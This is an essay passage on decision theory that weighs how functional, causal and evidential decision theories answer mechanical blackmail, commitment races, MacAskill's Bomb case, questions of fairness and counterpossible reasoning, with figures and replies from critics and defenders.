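If the victim commits to refusing and the blackmailer learns of it in time, the blackmailer does best to leave the victim alone. If the blackmailer commits to threatening everyone and the victim learns of it in time, the victim does best to pay. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, each loses $1,000,000.

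Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, named this kind of contest. He had in mind agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore whether someone created their situation to exploit them. The agent who commits earlier in time does not necessarily win, because a blackmailer who can predict her victim's commitment can respond to it before the victim makes it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* raises the same concern about powerful AI systems, which might lock in incompatible demands, though the ability to make credible commitments could also help them cooperate.

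*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about superintelligent AI, proposes that agents settle their own commitments before examining anyone else's. A blackmailer would then gain little by turning herself into what the post calls a rock with an ultimatum, because her victims would have committed before learning what she had done. Its author later noticed a possible flaw. A victim could make an exception for blackmailers who bound themselves without knowing about the exception. Giving in to them would avoid a pointless loss without encouraging anyone, so a blackmailer who committed without thinking about her victims might still succeed.

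A reader replied that refusal is meant to deter blackmailers from committing to ignore their victims' responses in the first place. If scheming blackmailers often disguised themselves as unthinking ones, victims would learn to refuse them all. For a follower of FDT, the answer depends on whether a refuser's total chance of receiving the letter, from both false alarms and blackmailers who have committed to threatening everyone, stays below the 0.1% threshold.

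A victim who can commit in advance also has a cheaper option than always refusing. Suppose he commits to paying with a probability of 99.8%, just below the blackmailer's break-even point, using a random device whose outcome she can't predict. She would lose $1,002 on average by threatening him, so she has no reason to do it if she cares about her expected gain. If she threatens him by mistake, his expected loss is $2,998, compared with $1,000,000 if he always refused. But if she has already bound herself to threaten everyone, he would still do $1,998 better on average by paying for certain.

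## Is refusing still rational once the letter has arrived?

A victim who has made no commitment can still pay when the letter comes. Critics of FDT think he should, even if he would have been better off as someone who refuses.

### Paying $1 to avoid ruin

Schwarz makes the point with a much smaller demand. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin him if it came out, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. The blackmailer would probably have left him alone if he were the kind of person who refuses, but she has already made the threat, so he can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz adds that the victim is certain he will never be in such a situation again, so refusing can't earn him a reputation that deters later blackmailers.

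FDT doesn't always recommend refusing here. It recommends refusal only when the false-alarm rate is below the demand divided by the damage. If the demand is $1 and ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, that threshold is one in a million. In 2022, a reader argued to Schwarz that FDT respects the common-sense difference between a demand for $1 and a demand for $99,000 when the damage is $100,000, since the thresholds are one in 100,000 and 99%. Schwarz agreed that FDT might recommend paying a blackmailer who makes enough mistakes. But his argument needs only one possible case in which FDT recommends ruin over paying $1, and a sufficiently accurate blackmailer would provide it.

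Refusing saves very little in such a case. If the false-alarm rate is one in two million, then among ten million refusers, five on average receive the letter and lose $5 million in total, while ten million payers would lose $10 million. Refusing saves each person 50 cents on average, but it ruins five of them. In real life nobody could trust an estimate of one in two million, which may be part of why refusing looks absurd. But Schwarz's objection doesn't depend on that doubt, and he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

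In a variant posted on an internet forum, a curse kills both the victim and the blackmailer unless the victim wires $1,000. The argument is that a policy of refusing may make such threats rarer, but this victim has already been threatened and, if he refuses, will die before he can benefit. That rules out defending refusal by its future benefits to him, as Schwarz's stipulation already did. It doesn't change FDT's calculation, which compares the two policies by their prospects before the letter arrives. If dying is as bad as losing $10 million, FDT recommends refusing at false-alarm rates below 0.01%. If no finite loss is as bad as dying, FDT recommends paying whenever the false-alarm rate is above zero.

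### A victim too proud to pay

Schwarz agrees that a tendency to resist blackmail is useful and that evolution may have favoured it. He thinks it can come from what people want, without any change in how they decide. Some people would rather ruin both themselves and the blackmailer than give in. Refusing has the best consequences for them, so CDT recommends it, and a blackmailer who knows their preference won't blackmail them. With the 2017 figures, such a person would have to dislike giving in more than losing $999,000.

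Pride is a cruder protection than FDT, because a proud victim refuses however inaccurate the blackmailer is. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a policy of refusing causes an average of $50,000 in damage to avoid a $1,000 payment. The reader who wrote to Schwarz in 2022 also objected that changing an agent's goals to get the right behaviour abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. This is a fair point about the thought experiment, because its payoffs already include any feelings about giving in. A proud victim therefore faces a different problem, and under CDT the original victim should still pay. But Schwarz's proposal does explain how people might come to resist blackmail, using a theory that philosophers understand well and an emotion that people have.

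### The bomb in the left box

The philosopher William MacAskill bases his objection on a general principle that he calls Guaranteed Payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Under this principle, an agent who is certain about the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. A victim holding the letter has this certainty, so by the principle he should pay.

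MacAskill's example, Bomb, makes breaking the principle look as bad as possible. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted the agent would take Right. She made one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions, and she wrote a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict him again.

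CDT and EDT recommend taking Right. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too and the Left box would almost certainly be empty. FDT would recommend Right only if burning to death were worse than losing $100 trillion trillion.

One commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw in his Bomb problem. If the simulation saw no bomb in Left, it would have taken Left. An agent who does see a bomb can then infer that the predictor has made a mistake, and even an updateless agent takes Right. Bomb is awkward for FDT only if the simulation saw the bomb too. Mechanical blackmail doesn't have this ambiguity, because the blackmailer predicts what the victim would do on receiving the letter.

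Otherwise the two problems are much alike. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a post defending a modified version of FDT, retells Bomb as a ransomware attack. Before encrypting a company's data, an extortionist predicts whether the company would pay. Taking Right corresponds to paying, and the note to the ransom demand. The only addition is that the extortionist loses something if the company refuses, which gives her a reason to leave alone companies that would refuse.

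Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replied to MacAskill that a decision problem should always be stated with an account of how agents come to be in it, which he calls the problem's construction. For mechanical blackmail, the construction consists of the blackmailer's rule for starting the program and her false-alarm rate. Demski judges policies updatelessly, by their average result across everything the construction might produce. By this standard, taking Left in Bomb is an excellent policy, and an agent who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who accepted odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and complains that he lost.

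MacAskill thinks the standard would make agents ignore what they learn. In his example, he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He thinks that by his earlier probabilities, he should still choose avocado. Demski answers that even by those probabilities, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich MacAskill turns out to like, so an updateless agent can respond to evidence.

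The comparison with the gambler is weaker because the gambler has nothing left to decide once the dice have fallen, while the victim can still save $999,000 by paying. The analogy works only if being a refuser counts as having already placed the bet, and the two sides disagree about whether the victim should go through with refusing. Guaranteed Payoffs and Demski's standard conflict whenever an agent can see that a good policy has turned out badly, so no one can consistently accept both.

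### Could the victim be a simulation?

Some defenders of FDT deny that the agent in Bomb knows he will burn. They say he might be the predictor's simulation, as in Treutlein's defence of EDT. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) points out that if the simulation takes Left, nobody burns and the real agent saves $100.

The post compares this to waking up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. Each room has a box that is worth $10,000 if the coin came up heads and carries a $100 fine if it came up tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. It is pointless to ask what to do if the coin came up tails, because nobody in the room can tell which way it landed.

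A commenter replied that the predictor might study the agent's brain without simulating it. The agent then couldn't be a simulation, yet FDT would still recommend Left. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent would know he is real. A self-interested simulation also wouldn't care what happened to the agent outside.

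Even without these objections, the argument doesn't show that the victim should refuse. Suppose the blackmailer always runs one conscious simulation, which cares only about the real victim's money. A follower of CDT who expects to pay thinks there is an even chance that he is the simulation. Refusing would save the real victim $1,000 if he is the simulation but cost an extra $999,000 if he isn't, so he pays. By the 2025 post's reasoning, he is both the simulation and the real victim, and must choose for both at once. But this assumes FDT's way of choosing, which the critics reject.

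### A good disposition and a rational act

Many critics accept that it is better to be a refuser. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a reliable predictor who blackmails only people who would hand over $100, and grants that it is better not to be one of them, but argues that once the threat has come, paying is rational because $100 saves the victim's life from ruin. On this view, refusers do better because the situation directly rewards people for being irrational.

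MacAskill turns this distinction into a theory, which he calls global CDT. It evaluates acts, dispositions, rules and anything else separately, each by its own causal effects. A victim who holds the letter therefore acts rightly by paying, even though it may be better to be the sort of person who refuses. He compares this to chess, where checkmate decides who has won but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly asking which procedure an agent should run, whereas CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right, so their theory isn't really a rival to either.

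Global CDT recommends becoming somewho refuses blackmail, but it also recommends paying if the letter comes. Nobody can follow both recommendations, because a refuser won't pay. MacAskill accepts this and says that an irrational act can result from a rational disposition. Global CDT also recommends becoming a refuser only when doing so can still influence the prediction. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has a copy of the agent's code, so the theory gives the agent no reason to change.

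The 2025 post denies that there are two things to evaluate, because one-boxers are simply the people who take one box. But under global CDT, the fact that refusers refuse doesn't make refusing rational. Demski's better answer is that separating the levels only makes the case for FDT clearer. If agents using CDT or EDT could choose which theory to use in future problems, they would often choose FDT, whereas agents using FDT would keep it.

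*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, emphasizes outcomes. People disagree about which decisions make sense, but almost everyone agrees that having more money and not dying in a desert are better. If the "rational" choice leads to a worse outcome, perhaps rationality is the wrong thing to ask about. One reader replied that this leaves open whether we mean the outcome of one decision or of having a certain decision procedure.

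*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes more. According to the post, critics judge the agent's choice in the branch he is in, while defenders judge his whole policy, and the word "rational" can't settle which of them is correct. This is an old dispute in game theory about whether an agent should honour a commitment that no longer benefits him. The post describes the disagreement fairly, but it doesn't help the victim, who has 24 hours to pay or refuse.

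### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the claim that FDT agents end up with more utility. Whether they do depends on which agents we count. These are the average losses at a false-alarm rate of 0.09%, if the blackmailer recognises every payer:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone she considers blackmailing | $1,000 | $900 |
| Only those who receive the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

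Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how all its followers do, including those who never receive a letter. They say it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if a parent should hide the correct theory of rationality from her. MacAskill replies that the best theory for her depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would hope that she followed something else. They would hope the same if they learned that she was already holding the blackmail letter, since they would want her to pay. Schwarz prefers to compare how agents do once they are in a given problem, however they got there, and by that test followers of CDT usually do better.

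He also describes a case in which he thinks FDT does worse by any measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, which leaves him less happy than a follower of CDT, who has none. One reader objected that this compares people with different payoffs, because only the FDT follower's existence depends on the choice.

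Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory does best everywhere, since someone could always reward or punish agents for the theory they follow. They limit their claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem itself, but they can't define fairness precisely. For example, a game could punish anyone who acts in the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses, while followers of other theories might win.

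Mechanical blackmail seems fair in their sense, because the blackmailer cares only about whether the victim would pay. They think this matters because FDT's followers can adapt to any rule about how people answer the letter, but not to a rule that punishes them for following FDT. If the blackmailer instead started the program only against people she expected to refuse, FDT would recommend paying, and its followers would do as well as anyone else.

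Schwarz objects that the word "depends" hides the disagreement. A follower of CDT would say the problem isn't fair, because the victim's loss depends partly on whether the program is already running, which he can't control. If we mean evidential dependence instead, EDT will often do best, so each theory wins by its own standard.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* tries to avoid this with an argument from symmetry. In Newcomb's Revenge, a predictor gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and lets everyone take another $1,000. Followers of CDT get $1,001,000 and followers of FDT get $1,000. A mirror-image problem, Newcomb's Apology, reverses these payoffs. If we give the two problems equal weight, they cancel out, leaving only fair problems for comparing the theories.

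A commenter replied that Newcomb's problem is unfair by another reasonable definition, because the predictor punishes people for choosing the most useful act in their situation. The symmetry argument can't be used to rebut this objection, because it depends on a definition of fairness to decide which problems should cancel out.

Demski thinks fairness can be made precise for games with a single player, in which chance and the player's choices determine what happens next. Nobody can state an unfair problem in this form, and the updateless policy always does best. But "best" again means best by the probabilities at the start of the game, the standard the critics reject.

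### If the procedure returned something else

An FDT agent compares paying with refusing by working out what would happen if its decision procedure returned each answer. But the procedure is a mathematical function, so it can't return a different answer from the one it does, just as 6288 + 1048 can't equal 3159. At least one of the two suppositions is therefore impossible.

Schwarz points out that mathematicians suppose impossible things, such as a largest prime number, but only to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT in fact returns "refuse", supposing that it returns "pay" would imply both that the letter comes and that it doesn't. He knows of no good theory of how to suppose something impossible without this result. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the problem is fatal, because FDT needs such a theory to reach almost any verdict.

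Demski agrees that this is a "grave difficulty" but thinks CDT has it too, because if physics is ultimately mathematics, imagining a different physical act also means imagining that some mathematical fact is different. Schwarz sees no such problem for CDT, because when its followers imagine taking one box, they can also imagine their decision procedure returning that answer.

A related problem is how to tell whether two things compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that displays the same digits as ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, and different functions if it means the same. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is right.

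*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to do without one. Its version of FDT treats two processes as equivalent if the agent can find and check a way to match their inputs and outputs, as anyone can with the two calculators. The agent acts on the match if it gains by doing so, and follows CDT if it finds no match.

These difficulties matter least when the blackmailer simulates the victim exactly. The simulation and the victim run the same procedure on the same letter, so they give the same answer, and nobody needs a theory of how different functions are related. Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid the impossible supposition by supposing "I am the kind of agent who refuses", which is possible even if it is false. An exact simulation of such an agent would refuse too, and the blackmailer would leave the program off.

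A blackmailer who guesses from character is much harder to deal with. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Suppose the blackmailer similarly goes by accent, because nearly everyone with a certain accent pays. She may be right almost every time, but a victim with that accent would get the letter whatever his decision procedure recommended. Under FDT, the link between his accent and paying is a mere correlation, so he should pay. Yet FDT might recommend refusing an equally accurate blackmailer who had studied how he reasons about threats.

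Most people who judge character fall somewhere between these two. They might go by a nervous face or a reputation for stubbornness. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argued that a driver who reads faces isn't running the hitchhiker's algorithm, so FDT wouldn't pay even in Parfit's hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how to measure the remaining dependence when the predictor's model is this rough.

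MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in how the predictor works could reverse what an agent should do. Demski replies that every theory that compares expected utilities has such tipping points, and that the dependence may be partial. For example, if a fairy tale had made 10% of Scots take both boxes, supposing that one of them chose differently might mean supposing that they all did.

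With the 2017 figures, this uncertainty makes little difference. Refusing is the better policy only if it makes the letter more than a thousand times less likely, and hardly any judge of character is that good. FDT therefore recommends paying her whether or not her guess depends on the victim's procedure. But if she demanded $600,000 to prevent the same damage, refusing would be better as long as it made the letter at least 41% less likely. An ordinary judge of character might be accurate enough for that. FDT would then recommend refusing only if her guess depends on the victim's procedure in the way FDT requires, and FDT has no settled method for finding out whether it does.
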